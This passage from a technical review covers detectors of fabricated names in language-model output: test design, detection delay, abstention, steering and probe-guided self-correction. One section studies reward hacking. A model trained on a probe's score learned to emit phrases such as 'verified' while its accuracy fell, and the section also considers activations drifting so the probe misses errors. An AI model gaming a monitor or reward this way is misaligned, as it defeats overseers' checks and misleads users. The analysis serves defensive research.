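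The type of error can also reverse a signal. One of the methods in *PARALLAX* measures how much a model's activations vary across ten sampled answers, assuming that a model varies more when it is guessing. On TruthfulQA it had an AUC of 0.27, because the false answers there are popular misconceptions, which the model repeats with little variation. Reversing the score would give 0.73, but an operator would have to know in advance which kind of error to expect.

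### Checking what a detector responds to

One way to find out what a detector relies on is to change one part of the text and see whether the scores change. Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, did this for detectors that judge a model's written reasoning. They used two edits:

- **FORCE** replaces the final answer with the correct one and leaves the reasoning alone.
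- **REMOVE** deletes the steps that announce the final answer.

Each response keeps its original label, so a response that reached the wrong answer still counts as wrong after the FORCE edit. A detector that really assesses the reasoning should still separate good responses from bad ones after either edit. Zollicoffer and colleagues tested seven existing methods and their own, TRACT, on four sets of reasoning problems with five models.

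RACE, which is designed to assess reasoning as well as answers, failed most clearly. With Gemma 3 27B on an object-tracking task, its AUC was 0.76 after FORCE but 0.55 after REMOVE. With the same model on graduate-level science questions, the AUCs were 0.24 and 0.59, respectively. RACE's scores evidently depended on how the final answer appeared as well as on the steps before it.

A version of semantic entropy had an AUC of exactly 0.50 after FORCE in all 20 combinations of model and task. This was inevitable because FORCE gives all ten samples the same answer, leaving no disagreement to measure. A method that compares the samples for contradictions was steadier, with an AUC that differed between the two edits by no more than about 3 points on three of the four tasks, but by up to 17 on the fourth.

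TRACT came closest to passing. It measures simple features of the reasoning, such as self-directed questions, increasing use of hedging words, and vocabulary overlap between samples. After FORCE, it had the highest AUC in 17 of the 20 combinations, and in most of them its AUC was nearly identical after both edits. However, much of this stability is built in, because TRACT deletes the answer announcement before it computes anything. Its AUC after FORCE also ranged from 0.45 to 0.84, so it was sometimes no better than guessing. Zollicoffer and colleagues describe the tests as necessary but not sufficient, and stability alone does not justify deploying a detector.

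All four tasks have a single correct final answer, so the results provide little direct evidence about names in long answers, but the idea is easy to apply to them. A developer could take the sentence that credits Mapp v. Ohio with the rule about police warnings and replace the case with Miranda v. Arizona. The score on the name should fall, because the sentence is now true and nothing else has changed. Replacing a famous case with an obscure one that is equally correct should leave the score low. If the score rises sharply, the detector is responding to fame. A probe may also react to the edit itself, so the developer should measure that effect by including swaps between names that are equally correct and equally well known.

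### Comparing scores from different tests

Scores from different tests often can't be compared. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) gives an example in which the same detector output scores anywhere from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the test marks errors by character, word, entity or sentence and which metric it uses.

Belikova and Rykov also measured how much a human annotator's score depends on the metric. Mu-SHROOM keeps each annotator's marks separate, and several people marked each answer, so they treated one person's marks as a detector's output and scored them against everyone else's. When the reference contained every character that any of the others had marked, the average score was 0.07 on a metric that requires identical boundaries, 0.57 on one that counts shared characters, and 0.75 on one that accepts any mark lying wholly inside a reference span.

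A published F1 of 0.57 could therefore describe a poor detector or one that does as well as a careful person. The lenient metric can instead overstate performance. A detector that marked a single character in each false span would get a perfect score while covering about 3% of the false text. Obeso and colleagues avoid most of this difficulty by scoring entities as whole units, but only because the test supplies the entity boundaries, whereas in real use software has to find the entities first.

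The origin of the errors also matters. Belikova and Rykov distinguish between errors that models make in normal use, errors that researchers provoke, and errors that researchers write themselves. The errors in LongFact++ are provoked, so its mix of errors, like its base rate, is probably unrealistic.

Running many detectors under identical conditions removes some of these differences. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors this way on 17 data sets, covering tasks from trivia to summaries and computer code. No level of access to the model was a safe choice across the board. Methods that use a model's internals had the highest potential scores but didn't reliably beat simpler ones, and results depended on both the task and the model. The benchmark scores whole responses, so it can't show which detector is best for entities, but it is good evidence that a ranking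 from one task may not hold on another.

### How late the warning comes

AUC also doesn't measure how quickly a detector responds. A detector that flags a false name 30 tokens after it appears may have a good AUC, but the user will already have read the name and the sentence built on it. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, measures this delay with methods that engineers use to detect faults in a production line. The delay is the number of tokens between the *onset*, which is the first hallucinated token in a response, and the alarm.

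A classic method for such problems, called CUSUM, keeps a running total of evidence:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + log[p₁(Xₜ) ÷ p₀(Xₜ)])

Here *Xₜ* is the set of measurements at token *t*, *p₁* is how likely those measurements are in hallucinated text, and *p₀* is how likely they are in correct text. Suspicious tokens raise the total, ordinary ones lower it towards zero, and the detector sounds an alarm when the total crosses a threshold. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but takes longer to reach.

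This leads to a minimum delay that no detector using the same measurements can beat on average:

minimum delay ≈ ln γ ÷ D

The number γ is the average number of correct tokens between false alarms, and *D* is the average evidence that each hallucinated token supplies. Itkin estimated *D* at 3.5 nats for 33 measurements of text from RAGTruth. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per token, γ is 100, and the minimum is ln 100 ÷ 3.5, or about 1.3 tokens. Another method of estimating *D* gives a minimum of about 1.6 tokens.

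Real detectors were much slower. These are the results at the same false-alarm rate, with delays that count only the onsets each detector caught:

| Detector | Average delay | Onsets caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, one token at a time | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
| Nonlinear, one token at a time | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
| Recurrent network, threshold on each score | 13.4 tokens | 30% |
| Recurrent network, running total of scores | 11.5 tokens | 24% |
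| Theoretical minimum | 1.3 tokens | |

The fastest detector in the table also caught the fewest onsets, so it may have been fastest partly because the onsets it caught were easier to detect. Itkin therefore also calculated an average delay that counts each missed onset as a delay lasting the rest of the response. This average was 56 to 66 tokens.

The fastest detector is 19 tokens faster than the slowest. Replacing the linear score with a nonlinear one accounts for about 13 of those tokens, and memory, which adds up evidence over time, accounts for another 4 or 5. The rest is within the margin of error. Rescaling the scores can't close the remaining gap because it doesn't make correct and false tokens easier to tell apart. Adding a measure of how much the response disagreed with five new samples didn't help either, although that measure contained new information.

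At a false-alarm rate of 1% per token, a response with no errors would trigger more than one false alarm on average, because the responses in this test averaged about 120 tokens. Limiting false alarms to 1% of responses would require a rate of about 1 in 12,000 tokens. By the same formula, the minimum delay would then rise to about 2.7 tokens, and the detectors would presumably miss even more fabrications.

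For fabricated entities, a delay of 11 to 13 tokens is too long to stop the name from appearing. Half of the entity spans that Obeso and colleagues examined had 5 tokens or fewer, so a typical name is complete well before the warning. The warning could still arrive before the next sentence.

Itkin's minimum delay of 1.3 tokens applies only to Itkin's measurements, which don't include activations, and RAGTruth concerns departures from supplied documents, so an entity probe might be faster. *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* does use activations and reports an average delay of 1.2 tokens, but it gives too little detail about false alarms for a fair comparison. An operator should measure the delay, the share of fabrications caught, and the number of false alarms per answer together at the chosen threshold.

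### Testing on real traffic

An operator can avoid many of these problems by testing the detector on a random sample of the conversations it will monitor. The assistant should run with its usual settings, including web search if users have it. Published tests are often narrower. Obeso and colleagues generated their long answers with very little randomness. They also left multi-turn conversations out of their medical test, so their results don't show how well the probes work on follow-up questions.

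People should check the labels against primary sources, without seeing the detector's scores. Automatic labels are particularly risky because when as few as 2% of entities are fabricated, most of the "fabricated" labels would be wrong. The checkers also need a category for entities they can't settle, and the operator should calculate the results twice, once counting those entities as correct and once as fabricated.

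The sample has to be large because recall is measured only on the fabricated entities, which are rare. To measure a recall of 70% to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, the operator needs about 81 fabricated entities. At a base rate of 2%, the operator would have to check about 4,000 entities to find that many, or about 67 answers with 60 entities each. Fabrications also tend to cluster in the same answers, which makes each one less informative, so it is better to sample many short answers than a few long ones.

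An operator can reduce the number of lookups by checking every flagged entity and only a sample of the others. With 4,000 entities at a base rate of 2%, the example detector would flag about 450. Checking all of those and 1,000 of the rest would take about 1,450 lookups instead of 4,000. This would measure precision well, but the 1,000 unflagged entities would contain only about 7 fabrications, so the estimate of recall could be anywhere from about 52% to 85%. Sampling more heavily from entities that scored just below the threshold should narrow this range, if the operator corrects for the uneven sampling.

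#### Results by type, language and subject

An overall figure can hide a group of users for whom the detector fails. Obeso and colleagues compared entity types using a standard tool that sorts entities into categories such as dates, people and organisations. A law firm would want separate results for case citations, and a hospital would want them for doses.

A detector can have the same AUC on two types of entity but different precision. Suppose 20% of references are fabricated but only 1% of dates, and the detector has a recall of 70% and a false positive rate of 10% for both. Then 64% of the references it flags are fabricated, compared with 7% of the dates. A separate threshold for each type would make sense in this case.

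Performance also needs to be measured separately for each language and subject, because probes can fail in a new language or on obscure subjects. Less common languages and subjects may need extra sampling, since 67 randomly chosen conversations might include only one or two in Arabic.

#### Choosing a threshold and calibrating the scores

The operator should set the threshold on one part of the sample and measure performance on another. Researchers usually calculate recall "at a false positive rate of 10%" by using the test labels to find the threshold that gives exactly 10%. The same threshold could produce a false positive rate of 5% or 20% on new answers.

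If users or other software will see the scores themselves, the scores should also be *calibrated*, meaning that about 80% of entities with a score near 0.8 are fabricated. A change in the base rate makes the scores miscalibrated even if the detector works exactly as before. Suppose the scores were calibrated on data in which 20% of entities were fabricated. If the real rate is 2%, a score of 0.8 corresponds to a probability of only about 25%.

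Recalibration only requires fitting a slope and an offset to the existing scores. In *PoP*, this reduced the average gap between predicted and actual error rates from 0.142 to 0.031. Recalibration doesn't change the ranking of the entities, so it can't fix a detector that confuses obscure names with invented ones.

#### Uncertainty, comparisons and cost

Every figure needs a confidence interval. A practical method is to resample the tested answers with replacement many times and measure how much the figure varies. Each sample should be made up of whole answers, not single entities, because errors in the same answer are related. Itkin resampled whole documents for this reason.

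The detector should also beat trivial alternatives, such as the baseline in *HalluScan* (2026) that labels every response as hallucinated. For entities, a rule that flags every reference and legal case, or one that uses only token entropy, is harder to beat. If a probe barely beats these, it may not be worth maintaining.

More complicated detectors can take much more time and memory for no clear benefit. In Hussain and Kantarcioglu's tests, DRIFT took about 1.2 seconds per answer once the activations were available and used 4.2 gigabytes of memory. SAPLMA took 0.11 seconds and used 0.6 gigabytes, and the two detectors' AUCs on HaluBench differed by only 0.004. Li and colleagues found that gathering the evidence, such as extra samples, often takes more resources than computing the score. The operator should also count the time people spend checking false alarms. At a base rate of 2%, the example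 detector raises almost six false alarms per answer, so if each takes a minute to look up, a user spends almost six minutes per answer checking names that were correct.

Writing down the requirements before seeing any results makes it harder to pick whichever threshold or subgroup looks best afterwards. For example, a legal research service might require the detector to catch at least 60% of fabricated citations with a precision of at least 40%, and require the lower ends of both confidence intervals to be above those figures.

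#### Retesting after model updates

A detector that passes its tests can still fail when the model changes. Belikova and Rykov note that detectors based on internal signals are often tied to one architecture, layer or saved version of a model. An update can therefore change what the same activations mean, even if the product's name stays the same. Changes to the system's instructions, the search tool or the number format used in the model's calculations are also reasons to retest.

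When the chat model is updated, retraining the detector may be easier than testing it again. The probes in *PARALLAX* came close to their best performance on TruthfulQA with about 250 labelled answers, although detecting single entities in long text probably takes more. Testing needs fresh labels every time, because the new model writes new answers. If the update makes fabrications rarer, precision falls even if recall and the false positive rate stay the same. The operator then has to set a new threshold or decide whether the detector is still worth running.

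## What to do when a detector flags an entity

When a detector flags an entity, an operator can log the flag, mark the text, look up the entity, stop the answer, or have the model correct what it wrote. These responses differ mainly in how much harm a false alarm does. Logging a false alarm does almost none, but acting on one to correct the text can replace a true statement with a false one. A detector that is accurate enough for logging may therefore be far too inaccurate for automatic correction.

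### Logging flags and marking the text

Logging is the safest way to start. The system scores every answer but changes nothing, and people look up a sample of the flagged entities. The operator learns how many flags are correct and which subjects produce the most flags, and can adjust the threshold without users noticing. Logging doesn't help the person reading the current answer, but it can lead to later fixes, such as requiring a search for legal questions.

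Marking the text also takes little computation, because the software only has to underline the tokens that scored above the threshold. But users still have to do the checking, and many don't. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on model output without verifying it. Marks might lead more of them to check, since looking up three names is much less work than checking a whole page.

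Experiments on how people respond to signs of uncertainty have had mixed results. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) summarises several of them. In one, confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the system's real accuracy but didn't improve their decisions, because people couldn't tell right outputs from wrong ones with similar scores. In another, several interventions made people less likely to over-rely on a model's advice but didn't make their reliance more appropriate, presumably because people also became more doubtful of good advice.

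Showing users sources seems to work better than showing them explanations. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study in which participants thought aloud while using ChatGPT to answer factual questions, and a controlled experiment in which other participants answered questions with the help of a single response. That response came with or without an explanation and with or without clickable sources. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources and visible inconsistencies made them rely less on wrong ones.

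These experiments mostly concern whole answers, so they are only indirect evidence about flags on single names. They suggest a flag will be more useful if it comes with something to check, such as a link to the empty search results for Tarrant v. Ellsmoor, than if it is just a colour.

Marks also change how people read the rest of the answer. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a detector for short spans of text, warns that users may assume unmarked text has been verified. With the detector from the earlier example and a base rate of 2%, an unmarked entity is false about 0.7% of the time, so unmarked text is safer than average. But it still contains 30% of the fabrications, and these may well be the confident, familiar-sounding errors that users are least likely to question. A marked entity is false only 12.5% of the time, so "check this name" is a more accurate label than "false".

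### Looking up only the flagged entities

The system can also check the flagged entities itself. Checking every claim would take too long for a live answer, but in an answer with 60 entities, the detector in the example would flag only about 7. SAGE, the claim checker described earlier, takes about 27 seconds and costs less than half a cent per short answer. If checking one entity in its sentence takes about as much time and money, seven checks in parallel would cost about 3 cents and finish in roughly half a minute. That is slower than a probe, but a user might still be reading a long answer when the results arrive.

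A lookup also removes most false alarms. If the checker is right nine times out of ten, the share of confirmed flags that are really fabrications rises from 12.5% to about 56%, while recall falls only from 70% to 63%. The lookup has to check the whole sentence, not just the name, because a search for "Mapp v. Ohio" alone would clear the case even if the model had misused it. Prasad and colleagues suggest a similar combination, in which a checker that uses more compute takes over when a probe's confidence is low.

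### Stopping the answer

If the risk looks high enough, the system can stop the model partway and decline to answer. Obeso and colleagues tested this on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. They used the LoRA probe with the KL penalty, so the same model could both write and score its answers. If any token scored above 0.5, the software stopped the model and returned a reply such as "I don't know".

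Without the probe, Llama 3.3 70B attempted 76.1% of the questions and got 27.9% of those right. With it, the model attempted only 19.1% but got 50.4% of them right. Expressed as shares of all the questions, wrong answers fell from about 55% to 9.5%, and right answers fell from about 21% to 9.6%. The same calculation for all five models gives:

| Model | Right, without probe | Right, with probe | Wrong, without probe | Wrong, with probe |
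|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.0% | 1.1% | 8.1% | 1.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21.2% | 9.6% | 54.9% | 9.5% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 5.5% | 2.9% | 24.0% | 4.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.4% | 2.1% | 54.4% | 7.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.4% | 1.3% | 75.0% | 9.9% |

The probe prevented 80% to 87% of the wrong answers, depending on the model, but also 46% to 71% of the right ones.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point, a refusal 0, and a wrong answer costs *c* points. Per 100 questions, Llama 3.3 70B then scores

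without the probe: 21.2 − 54.9c

with the probe: 9.6 − 9.5c

The probe improves the score if *c* is greater than about 0.26. But if *c* is greater than about 1, the score is negative even with the probe, and refusing every question would be better. At this threshold, the probe is therefore useful only if a wrong answer is somewhat harmful but no worse than a right answer is good. For more serious errors, the operator would need a stricter system that answers fewer questions.

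The trade-off looks worse for everyday questions, most of which the model gets right. If 95 of 100 answers were right and the probe stopped the same shares of right and wrong answers as it did for Llama 3.3 70B, it would stop about 4 wrong answers and about 52 right ones. The real loss would probably be smaller, because models are more confident in easy answers. Obeso and colleagues consider the current trade-off impractical for users who expect an assistant to be both accurate and helpful.

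A more accurate detector makes abstention much more attractive. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a Stanford student project, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained a probe on a small model that solves arithmetic puzzles. The probe had an AUC of 0.98, and when the system declined the half of the puzzles with the worst scores, accuracy on the rest was 98%, up from 55% overall. No entity detector comes close to this yet, because arithmetic puzzles are a narrow task with much cleaner labels than facts about the world.

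Stopping is particularly blunt in long answers, where one flag among dozens of entities ends the whole answer. The software could instead return to the point just before the flagged name and have the model continue without it. The made-up reply about defendants' rights might then mention "a later case" instead of Tarrant v. Ellsmoor. The user would lose only one detail, but the vaguer sentence could still be false and would be harder to check.

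### Warnings before the answer starts

A system can also estimate the risk of fabrication from the question alone, before the model writes anything. If the risk is high, the system could search the web, send the question to a stronger model or refuse to answer, and the user would never see the false name.

Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026), in *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, trained probes on five models with at most 9 billion parameters to predict wrong answers before the model generates them. Because there is no answer yet to label as right or wrong, they had the model answer each question ten times and trained the probe to predict the share of wrong answers. If 7 of 10 answers were wrong, the target was 0.7.

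The probe takes a weighted average of the activations at all the tokens in the question and turns it into a score:

risk = σ(w · Σ αⱼhⱼ + b), where αⱼ = exp(q · hⱼ) ÷ Σ exp(q · hₖ)

Here *hⱼ* is the list of activations at token *j*, and *q* is a learned list of numbers that determines how much weight each token gets. This lets the probe concentrate on an obscure name and largely ignore words such as "who was". These are the average AUCs over the five models for probes of this type, applied before and after the answer:

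| Questions | Before the answer | After the answer |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (short answers) | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Natural Questions (short answers) | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| HotpotQA (answers that combine several facts) | 0.65 | 0.72 |

For simple questions, most of the signal is available before the model starts to answer. A linear probe that gave every token in the question equal weight averaged only 0.63 on SQuAD. Asking the models to rate their own confidence before answering gave AUCs of 0.48 to 0.61 across the three sets, close to guessing.

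Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, found a weaker early signal. They tested linear classifiers on trivia questions with seven models of 117 million to 7 billion parameters. Just before the first token of the answer, the AUCs were between 0.48 and 0.66. In three of the four largest models, the signal seemed stronger at this point than four tokens later. They report that one of these differences remains significant after correction for seven tests, but its p-value of 0.012 is above the required 0.007. Miftakhova and Zaytsev's results therefore give stronger support for early warnings.

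Miftakhova and Zaytsev describe an earlier probe called KEEN, which uses only the activations for the subject of the question. It predicts how accurately the model will answer questions about that subject and how factual its open-ended text will be. This fits the evidence that models have an internal signal for familiar names.

None of these methods can predict which name will be false. A long answer may also contain dozens of names that don't appear in the question, and the risk that each one is false depends partly on what the model has already written. An early warning is therefore more useful for deciding whether to search than as a replacement for a detector that runs during the answer.

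### Steering the model away from an error

If a probe finds a direction in the activations that goes with fabrication, it is natural to try pushing the activations the other way, in the hope that the model will then give the true answer. Roy and colleagues tested this on their seven models with 500 trivia questions. They subtracted the average activations for right answers from those for wrong answers to get a direction *v*, and changed the activations just before the first token of the answer:

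h_new = h + αv

They tried six values of α, from −3 to +3 standard deviations, which gave 42 combinations of model and strength. No wrong answer became right in any of them. Yeung and Ramaswamy had a similar result with their arithmetic model, where pushing along the probe's direction affected accuracy no more than pushing in a random direction.

Finding nothing in seven models is weaker evidence than it sounds. In the main experiment, Roy and colleagues changed one layer at one position, and all the questions had short answers. Six of the seven models had no training as chat assistants, and the largest are far smaller than current systems. It is also slightly odd that exactly zero wrong answers became right, because even random disturbances should occasionally correct one. The intervention may have been too weak to change many answers, or requiring an exact match with the expected answer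 may have been too strict.

There is still good reason to expect steering to fail at correction, because reducing a number associated with guessing can't give a model an author's name it never learned. Steering might be more useful for making a model decline to answer, as it was when Ferrando and colleagues added the direction for unknown entities.

The same experiment shows why a probe should be compared with simpler signals. In the five models with at least 410 million parameters, token probabilities detected wrong answers better than the probe did. For Pythia-6.9B, the AUC was 0.761 for token probabilities and 0.660 for the probe. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 0.752 and 0.671. The gaps are therefore 0.101 and 0.081 in the paper's results table, but its introduction gives 0.157 and 0.087. Token probabilities work best on short answers, so the comparison is weak evidence about long ones.

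### Having the model repair its own answer

Correction works better when the model does it in words. Prasad and colleagues, at the interpretability company Goodfire, built a system that finds likely fabrications in a model's answer and has the same model retract or correct them. It runs on Gemma 3 12B and uses four probes. Two of them monitor the answer:

1. **Locating entities.** The first probe predicts, for each token, whether it belongs to the same entity as the token before it. This divides the answer into spans.
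2. **Classifying them.** The second probe estimates the probability that a span is false, from activations across the whole span. A score of 0.7 or more counts as a flag.
3. **Choosing a response.** In a separate conversation, the software tells the model that a "student" wrote the answer and a grader doubts the entity. The model decides to maintain, retract or correct it, and writes a short continuation.
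4. **Inserting the repair.** The software adds a retraction or correction to the answer after the flagged entity, and the model continues from there.

In one example, the answer called Babe Ruth a "12-time World Series champion". The inserted text began "...actually, let me check that" and gave the right number, seven. The false claim stays in the answer before the correction, so a user who skims or copies one line could still miss the correction.

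#### Rewarding good repairs

Without further training, Gemma was bad at correcting false entities. Prasad and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, grade more than 500,000 of its attempts. Only 14.7% fixed the error, and 72.9% didn't address it properly, for example by changing a detail that was already right. Retractions were easier, and 69.4% withdrew the right thing.

The researchers therefore used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and becomes more likely to produce those that earn a high reward. The system generated 32 candidate repairs for each flagged entity. Grading every one by web search would have been too expensive, so the reward came from the other two probes, which were trained on Gemini's grades. One predicts whether a correction succeeded, and the other whether a retraction did. A copy of the original Gemma also checked that each repair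 was readable and specific. Retractions could earn at most 0.65 and corrections 0.95, which encouraged the model to supply the right fact when it could.

Computing the rewards with probes cost about $3,818 for the first 300 training steps. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini would have cost at least $344,064, counting only search fees of $35 per thousand requests for 32,768 repairs per step. The probes were therefore about 90 times cheaper, but this comparison leaves out the cost of labelling their training data, which included about 5 million entities and 660,000 repairs. Labelling might add roughly $60,000 at the same search price. The probes would then be closer to five times cheaper for a single training run, though a developer could reuse the labels.

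#### Where the 58% reduction comes from

On the 999 test prompts, the full system reduced false entities by 58%. The averages per answer show how the total breaks down:

| Stage | False entities per answer | Contribution to the reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | |
| Trained model, without repairs | 15.8 | 10% |
| Trained model, with repairs left in the text | 9.6 | 35% |
| After subtracting successful repairs | 7.4 | 13% |

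The 10% comes from better first attempts, a side effect of training that rewarded only repairs. The 35% comes from how each repair affects the text after it. A model that has just corrected a date doesn't build on the wrong one, and it may also become more careful in general. The answers still contained 59.1 entities on average, compared with 63.6 from the original model, so the model wasn't simply saying less. However, some of those entities may be in the repairs.

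The 13% is a net figure. It counts both retracted and corrected entities as removed and subtracts the cases in which the model withdrew something true.

Much of the benefit doesn't require reinforcement learning. With the same monitoring and inserted repairs, the untrained Gemma produced about 31% fewer false entities than it did without them. A developer who already has a detector can try this with far fewer resources than training the model would take. The 58% figure comes from generating 32 candidate repairs for each flag and using the best one, but a single candidate gives about 57%.

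The monitoring had a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.56 in a test that was more realistic than most, because the system had to find the entities itself. Of every 100 false entities that the trained model produced, the system missed 44, corrected about 12, retracted about 20 and flagged but failed to repair about 24.

Training changed the model's general abilities little. Scores on ten standard tests stayed within about two points of the original model's, and Gemini picked the trained model's answers 50.9% of the time.

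#### When the repair is wrong

The most worrying result is that, after training, Gemma almost never kept a correct entity that the detector had wrongly flagged. Before training, it did so in about 29% to 44% of cases. The trained model therefore withdrew or changed about one correct entity per answer. This happened because keeping an entity earned no reward.

This matters little on prompts that produce 17 false entities per answer, but it would matter a lot in ordinary use. The detector flags about 2% of correct entities. If only 2% of entities were false, about 61% of its flags would be wrong, and the model would take back more true statements than false ones. Developers deploying such a system should reward the model for defending correct entities and train it on answers with realistic error rates.

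In about 3% of answers, a bad repair disrupted the text that followed. One prompt was about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real Supreme Court case. The model first corrected an error in its account of the case. It later wrote that it wasn't familiar with any such case, then kept discussing the case and retracting what it had said. An assistant that denies a real precedent could harm a lawyer as much as one that invents a precedent.

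The 58% also depends on Gemini's accuracy, because Gemini labelled the probes' training data and graded the final answers. If it regularly mislabels obscure facts as fabrications, removing those facts counts as an improvement. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 examples by hand but don't report how often Gemini was wrong.

### Whether training on a detector's score teaches evasion

Rewarding a model based on a detector's output encourages it to satisfy the detector, even when its answers are wrong. The model's activations could change so that the probe no longer picks up the error, or the model could learn wording that scores well whether or not the content is true. Either would leave the operator with a model that still fabricates and a detector that no longer works.

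Prasad and colleagues guard against the first danger by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model. The copy processes the trained model's written repairs, so the trained model gets no reward for changing its own activations. They write in their summary for Goodfire that changing behaviour turned out to be "far easier than changing representations".

They tested this by using the reward probes to choose the best of 32 repairs, once with activations from the original model and once with activations from the trained one. About 55% of the chosen repairs succeeded in each case, so the probes still worked on the trained model. The detector also worked about as well as before, finding 61% of the false entities in the trained model's answers compared with 62% in the original model's, although the training had never rewarded the model for avoiding flags.

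A frozen copy doesn't protect against misleading wording, because it reads the same words. Even so, the model evidently learned to make better repairs and not just to score better on the probes. The best evidence is that Gemini's grades, which weren't part of the reward, also improved. The share of correctly flagged entities that the model repaired rose from 17% to about 52%. But the training lasted only 360 steps, and Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that more training might change the result.

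Yeung and Ramaswamy used their arithmetic probe's score as the only reward for training a 0.5-billion-parameter model. Over 100 steps, the average score rose from 0.45 to 0.99, but the share of puzzles the model solved fell from 57% to 32%. In a second run, which started from a weaker version of the model, the score also reached 0.99 and accuracy fell from 30% to 17%.

The second run shows how this happened. In the probe's training data, right answers tended to come with orderly reasoning and phrases such as "step by step" and "verified". The model learned to produce the phrases without the arithmetic. By the end of the run, every response contained at least three of seven such markers, compared with 15% of responses from a model trained on real results.

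The two projects differ in too many ways to isolate the cause. Yeung and Ramaswamy replaced the scoring copy with the latest version of the model in each round, whereas Prasad and colleagues kept theirs fixed. But the exploit worked through the text, so it might have worked on a fixed copy too. Prasad and colleagues also capped the reward, used written checks alongside the probes, and penalised the model more strongly for drifting from its earlier behaviour. Their model was more than 20 times larger and had a different task.

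The quality of the reward matters. In an earlier version of the Goodfire system, the researchers rewarded repairs according to Gemma's own written judgement, and the model hallucinated more. When Yeung and Ramaswamy multiplied the probe's score by the result of actually checking the arithmetic, accuracy didn't collapse, because wrong answers could no longer receive a high reward. For facts about the world, the closest equivalent is a web search, and the probes were meant to avoid that expense.

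A probe can also stop working after unrelated training, and *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites such a case. This is another reason to retest the detector whenever the model is trained further. If the detector's score is part of the reward, the developer should also check a sample of the model's output by search throughout the training. In Yeung and Ramaswamy's first run, the score and the accuracy agreed closely at step 30, but by step 60 the score was 0.95 and the accuracy was 39%. A check every ten or twenty steps would have caught the problem early enough to stop the run.

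## Where detection fits among ways to reduce fabrication

A detector looks for false names a model has already produced. Developers can make the model fabricate less by training it to decline questions it can't answer, rewarding accurate answers, or letting it search while it answers. People can also check the finished text. All of these measures leave some errors, and a detector is worth adding only if it catches errors the others miss.

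### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces fabrication to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns to predict text. It can learn spelling from patterns, but birthdays follow no such patterns, so if someone's birthday appears in a single obituary, nothing about the date distinguishes it from the 364 wrong ones.

To estimate how many such facts a model will get wrong, Kalai and colleagues borrow a result from Alan Turing. The share of a sample that appears exactly once is a good estimate of how often the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model fresh from this stage should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact bound is

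error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here *s* is the share of facts that appear once, *E* is the number of possible wrong answers, *N* is the number of training examples, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from matching the training text. With 100 million examples, the bound for birthdays is 18% minus δ.

This doesn't make fabrication inevitable. A program that answered from a fixed list of facts and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never fabricate anything. The second stage of training, which turns the model into an assistant, could teach it to do something similar. Kalai and colleagues argue that it often fails to because developers optimise models for tests that reward guessing. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs *c* points and "I don't know" earns 0, a guess with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of

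p − (1 − p)c

For a model that is 10% sure of an answer, this gives:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score for guessing | Score for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 3 | −2.6 | 0 |
| 9 | −8.0 | 0 |

Without a penalty, even a very poor guess beats an honest refusal. Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence target *t* in the prompt and deduct t/(1 − t) points for an error, so that answering pays only when the model is more than *t* sure. The penalties of 1, 3 and 9 correspond to targets of 50%, 75% and 90%. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% target, but its formula gives 3.)

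OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a shorter account for general readers, illustrates this with the SimpleQA results for o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini. The older o4-mini ranks first by accuracy, with 24% right against 22%. But it declined only 1% of the questions and got 75% wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% and got 26% wrong. If one point is subtracted for each wrong answer, o4-mini scores −51 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4. A model that declined every question would score 0, higher than both.

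Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". A year later, *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) found the same in four widely used older benchmarks, MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K. Some scoring has changed. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, Anthropic's main score for Claude Mythos Preview on factual questions was correct answers minus incorrect ones, which amounts to a confidence target of 50%. But developers can publish such scores and still release models that guess, as GPT-6.2 Astra's high guessing rate on AA-Omniscience shows.

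### Training a model to decline

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, put the penalty into the training itself. A right answer earned 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. Their method samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all the attempted answers are wrong, abstaining is above average. If most are right, it is below average, so the model learns to keep answering. They also trained a version with a right-or-wrong reward, under which an abstention scored the same as an error. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over four sets of questions:

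| Training | Documents supplied | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | No | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Reward that allows abstention | No | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| None | Yes | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
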